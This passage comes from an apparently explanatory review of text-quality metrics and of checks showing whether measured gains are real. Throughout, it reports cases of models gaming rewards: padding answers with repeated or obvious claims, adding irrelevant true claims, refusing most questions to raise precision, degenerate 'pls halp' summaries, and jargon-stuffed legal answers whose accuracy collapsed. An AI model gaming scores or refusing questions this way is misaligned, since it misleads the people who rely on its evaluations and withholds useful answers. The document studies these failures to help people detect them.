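| No revision | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 |
| Faithfulness only | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| Completeness only | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 |
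| Conciseness only | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 |
| All three (ReFeed) | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 |

Naming the missing facts raised completeness by 15.6 points without lowering the other two scores. Feedback about conciseness alone made summaries less complete, so revising for one quality can damage another. Human ratings showed the same overall trend, which is a useful check because the two versions of the evaluator use the same method and may make the same mistakes.

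Specific feedback also makes a large difference on harder tasks. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first answers met every requirement on 29.5% of the problems. By the fifth version, this had risen to 31.3% without feedback and 94.7% with feedback that named the unmet requirements.

The 94.7% is a guiding score, because the feedback and the final check used the same checklist. When the feedback covered only half of the requirements, models fixed those and still struggled with the rest. Experts approved 96% of a sample of the checklist items, but they didn't grade the revised answers.

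#### How many rounds are useful?

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. They told it to improve the writing and preserve the content, but gave it no score to raise. With the most predictable settings, the first rewrite changed about 6% of the text on average and the last changed 0.03%. Most abstracts settled within a few rounds.

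Wu and colleagues had a Gemini model compare versions of ten abstracts, because a text that has stopped changing isn't necessarily better. The model chose the tenth rewrite every time and found no loss of meaning. Its average conciseness grade rose by 0.3 points after the first rewrite and by another 0.8 over the next nine, even though most of the editing happened early. Without human raters, it is unclear whether the small later edits justified the larger gain.

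More rounds of rewriting can also make the text worse. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model that kept rewriting its answers without a judge made them wordier, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. Results improved when a judge could reject a rewrite and keep the earlier version.

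## Does a better metric, or a second one, solve the problem?

A better metric or a second one can help, but neither solves the problem. Reward models agree with readers more often than ROUGE does, and factuality metrics look for errors that ROUGE misses, but researchers have raised both kinds of score while making the text worse. Checking the result with a different metric can fail because related metrics often make the same mistakes. One study rewarded summaries for sticking to their source text and got large gains that people confirmed, but the same reward led a smaller model to cut its summaries far too short.

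### Metrics learned from human choices

Reward models learn from people's choices between two texts. Training lowers this loss:

- loss = −log σ(score of the chosen text − score of the other text)

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one text scores one point higher than another, the predicted probability that people will choose it is 73%. If it scores two points higher, the probability is 88%.

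A metric trained on human judgements works fairly well on ordinary summaries, even of an unfamiliar kind. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model's choices matched a human labeller's 66.5% of the time, almost as often as two labellers' choices matched each other (66.9%). ROUGE matched the labeller's choice 55.2% of the time, less often than a rule that always chose the longer summary (62.4%).

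They also tested how much optimisation a reward model can withstand. They trained a series of summarisers to raise this reward, using an earlier version of their reward model:

- reward = reward model's score − β × log(summary's probability under the new model ÷ its probability under the original model)

A smaller β lets the summariser move further from the original model. With light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries better than before. With more, they liked them much less than the reward model predicted, and eventually predicted and actual preferences were anti-correlated.

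The worst summaries came from a model at a KL divergence of about 250 from the original, whereas choosing the best of 1,000 samples gives a divergence of only 5.9. The model's summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of unrelated posts also contained "stubbornly" and triple question marks, and often ended with "pls halp". They still conveyed the gist of the posts but were badly written. The "pls halp" ending may reflect the same bias that favoured summaries ending in "What should I do?"

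A reward model can still be a good target when optimisation against it is moderate. Labellers preferred the larger final model's summaries to the reference summaries about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length. However, improving the reward model takes a lot of human labour. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

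*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are much the same thing. Both score text, and both can rely on superficial features that happen to correlate with quality. The main difference is that metrics tend to be specialised, while reward models usually have to judge many kinds of task. Yet fewer than 10% of the citations in Gehrmann's sample crossed from one field to the other.

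Two small experiments suggest that a general-purpose language model is not always a better judge than a specialised metric. On difficult pairs of English-to-Chinese translations, CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, picked the translation people preferred 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese to English, GPT-4o did better, with 77% to CometKiwi's 59%. Gehrmann also asked language models whether summaries were faithful to their articles. Their answers had a correlation of at most 0.50 with human judgements, compared with 0.59 for an older model trained for the task. A team can test both kinds of judge on the same data to see which is better.

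### Metrics aimed at facts

A factuality metric measures whether a source text supports what a summary says, which is narrower than overall quality. Many of these metrics use an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. Such a metric should give a low score to the false Acme and Borealis text, which received a perfect ROUGE-1 score.

Some factuality metrics also give higher scores to empty phrases. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested two such phrases on six metrics. One was "the document discusses", which they built from word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries. The other was a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document.

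On four of the six, either phrase on its own scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Adding a phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting its factual errors. In one hand-picked case, the score for a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76. The phrases often raised scores more than switching from small, older summarisers to much stronger ones such as GPT-4.

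The most robust metric was GPT-4o mini, prompted to rate consistency with the source. It gave corrected summaries higher scores, and the phrases barely changed its ratings. Xu and colleagues found that language-model judges reward most manipulations, but the two studies tested different ones and asked the judges different questions, so the findings may not conflict.

When scoring summaries, GPT-4o mini sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents altered to contain false statements, along with one summary that matched the document and another that was true but contradicted the document. GPT-4o mini scored the true summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake with accurate documents. The rate is low, but it could matter for fiction or recent news, where the source often differs from what the model learned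 in training.

#### Repeated and obvious claims

FActScore measures the share of claims in a biography that the evidence supports. A writer can raise the score by repeating a supported claim or by adding obvious ones, such as that the subject is a person.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, present a filter that removes such claims before the check:

1. A language model splits the text into claims, as usual.
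2. Each claim gets a weight of −log(probability of the claim, given obvious facts about the subject). A claim with a probability of 0.95 has a weight of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.02 has a weight of 3.9.
3. A program selects the claims with the highest total weight, on the condition that no selected claim implies another.
4. The metric checks only the selected claims.

Suppose a biography of Ida Falk says in five different ways that she designed the Orsa Bridge, and also gives the wrong birthplace. Five of its six claims are true, so its score is 83%. The filter removes four of the repeated claims, leaving one true claim and one false one, and the score falls to 50%.

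Jiang and colleagues tested the filter by training two language models, Mistral-7B (2023) and the much weaker GPT-2 (2019), to write bad biographies.

| Biographies | FActScore | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
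| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 scored far higher than Mistral's normal answers by saying almost nothing, but Mistral's normal answers came first once the filter was applied. The filter can also lower the scores of ordinary text. On medical questions, the score for Mistral's normal answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues tested the filter only on the two tricks they had designed it to stop, and they warn that other tricks may still work.

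#### A factuality reward that pays for irrelevant claims

A claim can be true, specific and new to the text, yet have nothing to do with the question. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examined this problem in October 2026, when they tried to reproduce five published methods for training models to be more factual. One of them, which they call FactGRPO, uses essentially this reward:

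- reward = supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1) + 0.1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer

An answer with 13 claims, all supported, earns 13/14, or 0.93, whatever the claims are about. If they are irrelevant, the answer loses at most the extra 0.1. Amatya and colleagues also trained a model on the first part of this reward alone. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model earned 0.93 for saying that it had no information about him and then describing what garden designers do.

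The same flaw affects the evaluation. Amatya and colleagues scored all five methods with VeriScore, a metric that checks each claim against web search results, and then recalculated precision after a language model removed the irrelevant claims. Every method started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Model | Biographies, before | Biographies, after | General questions, before | General questions, after |
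|---|---|---|---|---|
| No factuality training | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

Precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions for every model that wrote full answers. Among those models, FactGRPO went from having the highest precision on general questions to tying for the lowest, although its difference from the untrained model was never statistically significant.

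These drops probably overstate the problem. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 claims. Where they agreed with each other, they judged 99% of the claims the filter had kept to be relevant, but only 55% of those it had removed to be irrelevant.

The results also don't show that the reward taught the model to add irrelevant claims. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained at least one, which was at the low end of the range for models that wrote full answers. FactGRPO averaged 1.1 irrelevant but supported claims per biography, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. Adding such claims would raise the reward, but the training run had only about a tenth of the published number of steps and may have been too short for the model to learn this. None of the five methods clearly beat the untrained model overall, but all five had smaller training budgets than in the original papers.

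Two other results show how precision can reward saying less:

- **Very short answers:** FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because its answers were about three words long. They averaged 0.6 claims each, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model.
- **Refusals:** KnowRL's creators had released a trained model whose reported score leaves out questions it declines to answer. On 500 factual questions, the score rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, although the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The model had declined 93% of the questions, compared with 10% before training.

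KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right scores 3p − 1 points on average if it answers, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. That may be a sensible rule for a cautious assistant, but it means a model can score higher without knowing more.

### Scoring with a different metric

The usual advice is to optimise one metric and report another. The best evidence on whether this works comes from machine translation, which has more metrics and more human ratings than summarisation. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for the distortion caused by using the same metric, or a related one, both to develop a system and to evaluate it.

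In one experiment, a language model generated 20 translations of each sentence. The experiment used minimum Bayes risk decoding to select the translation most similar to the others on average, as measured by a metric. The table shows results from English to Chinese. COMET, BLEURT and CometKiwi are neural metrics trained on human ratings of translations, while chrF counts shared runs of characters. Higher is better in every column.

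| Metric used to choose | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Each neural metric's score was highest for the translations chosen using that metric. CometKiwi scores also rose in both cases, so a team that chose translations with COMET and reported CometKiwi would have seen what looked like independent confirmation. Scores on the two overlap metrics fell by three to five points. In the three other language directions, COMET scores rose when BLEURT was used to choose the translations, and vice versa.

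Average scores don't show where the distortion occurs. Pombal and colleagues compared COMET with chrF sentence by sentence and found that the two metrics agreed on whether the translation had improved for about 63% of sentences. In most of the others, roughly a third of the total, COMET rose and chrF fell.

Human ratings confirmed that the scores were inflated. At a 2024 translation competition, a system that used COMET in this way came first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but not with human raters. The organisers' preliminary ranking had used two other neural metrics, MetricX and a version of CometKiwi, so leaving out COMET was not enough to prevent the inflation.

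Using a metric to select training data had a milder effect. Pombal and colleagues trained versions of a small model on 80,000 examples chosen either at random or with one of three metrics. On each of the three, the model trained on that metric's selection scored highest, so the scores couldn't show which selection was best. But on almost all the metrics, the models trained on selected data scored higher than the one trained on random data.

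#### When metrics disagree

A very different kind of metric can reveal a problem, but it doesn't show which metric is right. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) used CometKiwi to select the best of up to 1,024 translations and evaluated the results with several other metrics.

Four bilingual raters scored 50 passages translated from English to Japanese, and their scores confirmed the gains. With selection, the smallest model's average rose from 45.7 to 62.2 out of 100, and the largest model's rose from 69.4 to 74.6. Much of this improvement did not show up in BLEU or a version of chrF. On those metrics, no smaller model with selection scored above a larger one without it, but the raters gave a 7-billion-parameter model with selection 67.4 and a 14-billion-parameter model without it 60.2.

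The overlap metrics were probably right for translation from English to Icelandic, a language with much less training data. Neural metric scores rose steadily as the number of candidates grew, while BLEU and a version of chrF fell for every model except the largest. The selected translations often switched into unrelated languages such as Chinese. Tan and colleagues had no human ratings for Icelandic, but a translation that switches into Chinese is clearly bad. CometKiwi, which was used to select the translations, failed to penalise this switching, and so did the neural metrics that played no part in the selection.

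Language models used as judges may also make the same mistakes. In Gehrmann's test of faithfulness to an article, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same answer 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. A second judge that nearly always agrees with the first adds little evidence, especially if both are wrong about the same texts.

#### Correcting the inflated score

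Pombal and colleagues' own remedy, MintAdjust, estimates what the inflated metric would have shown without interference:

1. Take translations from a system that didn't use COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
3. Score the affected system's translations with the other metrics, and use the predicted COMET scores in place of the real ones.

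If a translation gets a high COMET score but mediocre scores on other metrics, its corrected score should be lower. The method needs no human ratings, but interference also inflates some of the other metrics, although usually by less.

They tested it on comparisons between the affected system and others from the 2024 competition. The measure of success, soft pairwise accuracy, compares how confident a metric and the human ratings are that one system beats another:

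- soft pairwise accuracy = average of 1 − |human p-value − metric's p-value| over all pairs of systems

| Method | All comparisons | Comparisons with the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Across all comparisons, the correction improved on plain COMET by only 0.0001. The gain among the strongest systems was larger, at 0.007, but still small. Plain COMET also did slightly better than each single alternative, even though the system had used COMET to choose its translations. Switching metrics, as is usually advised, would have made this evaluation slightly worse.

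With a different set of metrics and more systems to learn from, MintAdjust reached 0.866 on all comparisons. But Pombal and colleagues chose that version after comparing many on the same test data, and a simple average of the same metrics reached 0.846. Much of the gain may therefore come from choosing better metrics. The test also covers only one affected system, and nobody in these studies tried the method on summaries.

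### An entailment reward that worked

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, optimised a factuality metric directly and got better summaries. They started with an 11-billion-parameter T5 model that had already learned to write one-sentence summaries of XSum news articles. They then trained it with this reward:

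- reward = (1 − α) × log(probability that the article entails the summary) + α × log(summary's probability under the original model ÷ its probability under the new model)

The second term penalises summaries that the original model was unlikely to write. Raters answered four yes-or-no questions about summaries of 100 articles, with three raters for each summary. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the version with the weaker penalty (α = 0.1).

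| Question | Before | After | Reference summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it understandable? | 99.0% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Does the article support it? | 27.3% | 56.6% | 23.6% |
| Does it cover what is important? | 61.6% | 78.0% | 62.6% |
| Is it concise? | 35.0% | 61.0% | 30.3% |

The reward measured only support from the article, so the gains in importance and conciseness are especially good evidence that the model improved. But ROUGE-1 fell from 45.3 to 41.8. A team that judged the model by ROUGE would have rejected a version that people rated at least as highly as the old one on every question.

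#### What the summaries lost

The new summaries were also shorter, averaging 17.7 tokens instead of 21.7, partly because the model learned to leave out risky details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which further training had changed the entailment model's verdict on a summary, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the summary had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had become vaguer. In one summary, two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". That is safer if the article doesn't mention Florida, but it no longer tells the reader where they landed. None of the four questions asked specifically about missing details.

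The entailment model was also far more lenient than the raters, accepting 94.7% of the new summaries when the raters found only 56.6% fully supported. Many of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a job title that wasn't in the article, and the entailment model had accepted most of the summaries that contained them. Further training on the same reward can't fix errors that the reward doesn't detect.

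Still, the score rose about as much as human ratings did, by 31 points compared with 29. In a version with a stronger penalty (α = 0.2) and less random sampling, the score rose 19 points and human ratings rose 12, so the close match may be partly luck.

Roit and colleagues also compared their model with Stiennon and colleagues' human-feedback model on Reddit posts. Their model scored higher on entailment, 99.4% to 94.6%, but they had trained it to raise that metric. It also scored higher on a separate metric based on question answering, 77.6 to 74.2. Without human raters, these scores don't show which summaries people would prefer.

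#### Why this reward succeeded

One likely reason is that the reward compared each summary with the article instead of a reference. Raters found only 23.6% of the XSum references fully supported by their articles, so a ROUGE reward would have pushed the model towards texts that often contain unsupported details. The original model had also learned to add such details, so there was a large and common fault to correct. One-sentence summaries also leave little room for the padding that can inflate claim-based scores.

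How the researchers used the metric also mattered. When they used the same entailment model just to remove unsupported examples from the training data, the share of supported summaries rose only from 27.3% to 31.3%.

The summariser's size also seems to have mattered. With the same settings, a T5 model with 220 million parameters raised its entailment score by writing summaries only about half as long as the references. Roit and colleagues suggest that larger models adapt better to a new reward. They also think a larger original model is better at assigning low probability to uninformative summaries, which would make the penalty more effective.

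The penalty had to be weak enough to let the model change. The version with α = 0.1 got better human ratings than the one with α = 0.2 on all four questions, although the two also differed in how randomly they chose words. Roit and colleagues didn't test a penalty below 0.1, so it is unclear how much weaker it could have been before the summaries became too vague to be useful.

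## Which checks show that a gain is real?

The best evidence that a gain is real comes from readers, who can compare the draft and the revision without knowing which is which, or try to use each text for its purpose. Both tests take a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with easier checks, which can reveal many false gains but can't confirm a real one. The table lists the checks from easiest to hardest.

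| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Score trivial baselines | The score rises without useful work | That a text which beats them is good |
| Compare at equal length | Extra words explain the gain | Whether the extra words were useful |
| Damage texts on purpose | Errors that the score misses | That the score rewards improvements |
| Hold back references, entities or questions | The gain is limited to what the system saw | Faults that the score always misses |
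| Use a different kind of metric | One of the metrics is misleading | Which one |
| Have readers compare texts blind | Which text readers prefer | Errors that readers overlook |
| Test what readers can do with the text | Whether it serves its purpose | Qualities outside the test |

### Trivial baselines

Three trivial baselines, or texts that take no skill to produce, are worth scoring next to any revision: the opening sentences of the source text, the draft with a list of names added at the end, and the unchanged draft, which often beats real revisions on ROUGE-L. If adding the names raises entity recall as much as the revision does, the revision's gain is not evidence of better writing.

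How much it means to beat a baseline depends on the material. Stiennon and colleagues worked mainly with Reddit posts because the first three sentences of a news article already make a strong summary. Simple extracts from Reddit posts got poor ratings, so they are much easier to beat.

Baselines can also show that a metric is weak. In the same study, the larger reward model scored the reference summary above three random sentences from the post only 59.5% of the time.

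### Length control

If revisions are longer than drafts, readers may prefer them for that reason alone. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this with a logistic regression, which they fitted to their human comparisons. It had two inputs: which system wrote each summary, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. In symbols:

- probability that readers prefer A to B = σ(strength of A's system − strength of B's system + b × log(length of A ÷ length of B))

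The function σ turns a number into a probability, as it did for reward models. Fitting the regression estimates each system's strength and b, the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero, which leaves the preference expected if length had no effect.

Suppose readers prefer a tool's revisions 60% of the time, the revisions are typically 20% longer than the drafts, and b is 1. A probability of 60% corresponds to 0.41 inside the brackets. Subtracting log 1.2, or 0.18, leaves about 0.22, which corresponds to 56%. The regression can estimate b only if the length ratio varies between pairs. If every revision were exactly 20% longer, the regression could not separate the effect of length from the effect of the tool.

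In the Reddit study, correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the human-feedback models' summaries to the references by about 5 points. The larger model's rate after the correction was the 65% given earlier. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over an ordinary model of the same size.

Correcting for length can remove part of a real gain. If a revision is longer because it now says who closed the bridge, the extra length is part of the improvement. A team should therefore report the preference with and without the correction.

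Extrapolating to lengths that a system rarely produces is also risky. On news articles, the larger feedback model's summaries averaged 175 characters and were rated 5.25 out of 7 on average, and each extra 100 characters went with a rise of 0.87 points. The model hardly ever wrote summaries as long as the references, which averaged 314 characters. Extending the trend to that length predicts a rating of 6.46, higher than that of any system in the study.

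### Deliberate damage

A damage test adds known errors to a text and checks whether the score falls. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) inserted up to three factual errors into reference summaries and scored the results against the source texts. The table shows how non-entity errors affected the scores of XSum summaries.

| Errors inserted | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
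|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.61 | 2.56 | 9.32 | 83.76 |
| Up to 1 | 10.76 | 2.56 | 9.42 | 83.56 |
| Up to 2 | 10.86 | 2.54 | 9.49 | 83.38 |
| Up to 3 | 10.92 | 2.52 | 9.55 | 83.26 |

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose as the summaries became less accurate, but fell when the errors involved entities. On summaries of conversations, both scores fell for both kinds of error. A team therefore needs to run the test on its own kind of text and several kinds of error.

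A metric can pass these tests and still be of little use. BERTScore fell in all of them, but on 250 conversation summaries written by models, its correlation with the level of factual error was 0.03, when it should have been clearly negative. Models' own errors may be harder to detect than errors that a program inserts.

Shuffling a text's sentences tests whether a metric penalises poor organisation. In Stiennon and colleagues' test, the larger reward model scored a post's first three sentences higher only 75.5% of the time when they were in their original order rather than shuffled.

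The size of the drop matters too. If swapping two people's roles lowers a revision's score by only half a point, a revision that gains 2 points could easily still contain such an error.

### Held-out material and a different metric

A tool given a reference, a list of entities or a set of questions may improve the text only on those items. Held-out questions exposed this problem in rewriting loops. A team can run the same check with entities by giving the tool half of the important ones and scoring the text on the other half, but a tool that lists every name in the source will do well on both halves.

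A different kind of metric may catch such a fault, unless it shares the first metric's weaknesses, a problem called metric interference. In Tan and colleagues' English-to-Icelandic experiment, CometKiwi gave a single translation of one sentence 0.30. The highest-scoring of 1,024 candidates got 0.80, although it was almost entirely in Chinese. The overlap metrics penalised this kind of output, and anyone who read the text would have noticed the problem. Reading a few of the highest-scoring outputs takes very little time.

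The second metric can be simple. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, compared metrics on short hotel descriptions written by a language model, measuring how well each metric matched the share of people who saw an error in a description.

| Metric, comparing the text with its source | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|
| Newer entailment model | 0.67 |
| Shared words | 0.63 |
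| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.41 |
| Older entailment model | 0.08 |

Counting shared words worked almost as well as the best entailment model, while an older entailment model was nearly useless. This supports overlap scores only in a narrow setting, because the descriptions were very short, were compared with the source text instead of a reference, and were checked only for errors.

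### Following a score during training

When a team trains a model to raise a score, it can measure the score and the real goal at regular checkpoints. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, did this with a model that answered yes-or-no legal questions. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on a reward that ignored whether the answer was right:

- reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

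Each part measures how many standard deviations an answer is above or below the original model's average, capped at 3 in either direction. The table shows three early checkpoints from a run of 476 steps. Sahoo and Shenk designed the style score, a separate measure, to detect answers that merely look lawyerly.

| Step | Reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 | 0.890 |
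| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 | 0.916 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 | 0.937 |

Between steps 15 and 30, the number of correct answers fell from 42 to 37, which could be chance. By step 45 it was down to 28. A team that had decided in advance to stop after a drop of 10 points would have stopped at step 45, with less than a tenth of the training done.

Sahoo and Shenk let the training continue, and the reward averaged about 1.0 over the second half. On a separate set of 320 questions, accuracy fell from 0.500 before training to 0.072 afterwards. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and got only four right that it had previously got wrong.

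Most of the drop came from missing answers. The share of responses with a proper "Yes" or "No" line fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens and were meant to end with the answer. Because longer responses earned more reward, the model filled the available space, and the limit may have cut off the answer. Sahoo and Shenk couldn't tell whether this happened or whether the model had learned to avoid answering. Accuracy on the questions it still answered was 65.7%, compared with 55.6% before, but there were only about 35 of them, too few to show that its legal reasoning hadn't got worse. They also tested only one model with one random seed.

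A useful monitor has to measure something that the reward doesn't. The style score was little help as a warning because it depends almost entirely on length, which the reward also encouraged. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, whether right or wrong. A second check tested whether the cited case names looked plausible. All 12 names it found passed, but the check only required each party's name to have at least three letters.

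No set of correct answers can show whether a revised text is better, so a team building a revision tool would need readers to compare a small sample of texts at each checkpoint. If the team uses those comparisons to choose the best checkpoint, it should test that checkpoint on new texts, because the result may be partly due to luck.

### Blind comparisons by readers

In a blind comparison, readers see the draft and the revision in random order, without labels, and choose the better one. They also need the source text.

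Who the readers are and what answers they can give also matter. In *Information Satisfaction*, people compared summaries written in response to their own research questions, so they knew what they needed from the text. They could also choose "neither", because a forced choice would have hidden cases where both summaries were bad.

Asking raters about content and style separately can reveal a trade-off. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people rate summaries by humans and by five recent models on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing who wrote them. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source. For coherence, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the humans.

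Liu and colleagues think such trade-offs help explain why studies that ask only for an overall preference often favour language models. But their own raters also ranked the human summaries higher overall, in 66% to 90% of comparisons. In a smaller study by Casola and colleagues, Claude 3.5's summaries got slightly higher ratings than human ones, so the result seems to depend on the texts and the raters.

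#### An invented audit

Suppose a revision tool raises ROUGE-1 by 2 points and entity recall by 10 points. Readers then compare 200 drafts with their revisions and prefer the revision in 112 pairs, or 56%. With p as the observed share and n as the number of pairs, the 95% confidence interval is:

- p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

This gives 0.56 ± 0.07, or 49% to 63%. The interval includes 50%, so the audit doesn't show that readers prefer the revisions. It doesn't show that the tool is useless either, because a true preference of 60% would also fit the result.

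The test was too small to settle the question. If q is the true preference, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is:

- pairs needed = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q × (1 − q)))² ÷ (q − 0.5)²

| True preference for the revision | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 65% | about 85 |

With 200 pairs, the team had about a 29% chance of detecting a true preference of 55%. If readers call 15% of pairs a tie and the team leaves those out, it needs about 920 comparisons to get 780 usable ones.

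The team should fix the number of pairs in advance. If it keeps adding pairs and stops as soon as the interval excludes 50%, it will too often find a preference that isn't there.

These formulas also assume that the judgements are independent. If ten readers each judge the same 78 pairs, the 780 judgements contain less information than judgements of 780 separate pairs would. Deutsch and colleagues found a similar problem when estimating how well a metric agrees with people. Their 95% intervals should have contained the system-level result for new systems and documents about 95% of the time. Intervals that allowed only for variation in the documents contained it 58% to 70% of the time, while those that allowed for variation in both systems and documents contained it 82% to 98% of the time. An audit that uses the same texts and readers repeatedly should allow for variation in both.

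### Tests of use

A preference shows which text readers like, but readers may like a text that does not serve its purpose. A test of use measures what readers can do with the text when each is given one version at random.

*Translating Legalese* (2023) describes such a test with 120 people. For each of several court cases, they read either a summary by legal professionals or a simpler one by GPT-4. They then answered two factual questions, one about the area of law and one about which way the court had decided, before giving their opinion of the summary.

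A test like this is limited by its questions. A reader who has understood nothing will still get a two-way question right half the time, and even one who answers both correctly may still have misunderstood the court's reasoning. Tests of use also need many readers. With one question per reader, detecting a rise in correct answers from 70% to 80% takes about 290 people in each group.

Asking people whether they understand a text is cheaper than testing whether they do, but it doesn't measure the same thing. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from other scientific fields favoured simplified summaries for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. But replacing terms such as "NP-hard" with everyday phrases sometimes made the summaries less precise. Readers may feel they understand such a summary better while learning something less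 accurate.

### The limits of human judgement

Even careful readers disagree about which text is better, but combining several opinions helps. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. They trained their labellers closely and discussed difficult cases with them. A researcher agreed with a single labeller 78% of the time and with the combined view of at least three labellers 84% of the time.

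Some disagreements between labellers are about whether accuracy or coverage matters more. In one comparison, a summary of a post about wedding dress shopping included doubts about trying on dresses that the writer hadn't expressed. The other summary was accurate but missed the post's main point. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. A team that cares most about accuracy should therefore ask labellers about it separately.

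Crowd workers can be much less reliable. After three pilot studies, Schmidtová and colleagues paid 124 people to mark errors in the hotel descriptions, with a bonus for careful work. Only 24% passed the attention checks, one of which described a Dubai hotel with views of the Hudson River. Experts examined 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 weren't errors. The workers did worse with longer source texts, apparently because they marked facts as errors when they couldn't find them quickly.

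### When a language model can replace readers

A language model can replace a human rater if it agrees with people about as well as another person would. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, turn this idea into a statistical test:

1. A program draws a random sample of rated texts and takes three human ratings of each.
2. It replaces one of the three ratings with the language model's.
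3. It measures how much the agreement between the ratings changes, then repeats the process many times.
4. The model passes if the loss of agreement stays within a set margin in more than 95% of the repeats.

The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha. With three ratings per text, the margin is:

- margin = 0.1 × (1 − agreement between people)

On the SummEval news summaries, human agreement was 0.60, so the margin was 0.04. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.65. Replacing one person with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54, a drop larger than the margin, so GPT-5.6 Terra failed the check.

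Across 20 datasets, models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The count rose to 95 when Omar and colleagues used each model's best prompt, but this figure is optimistic because they chose the best of up to five prompts on the same data. On a set of images with known labels, the test passed eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

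About 100 texts are often enough, but the human raters must agree with each other to some extent. Omar and colleagues recommend a minimum agreement of 0.2, because in their simulations even random answers could pass when human agreement was below 0.1. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs, and also among the four raters of the Chain of Density summaries, whose agreement was measured on a similar scale.

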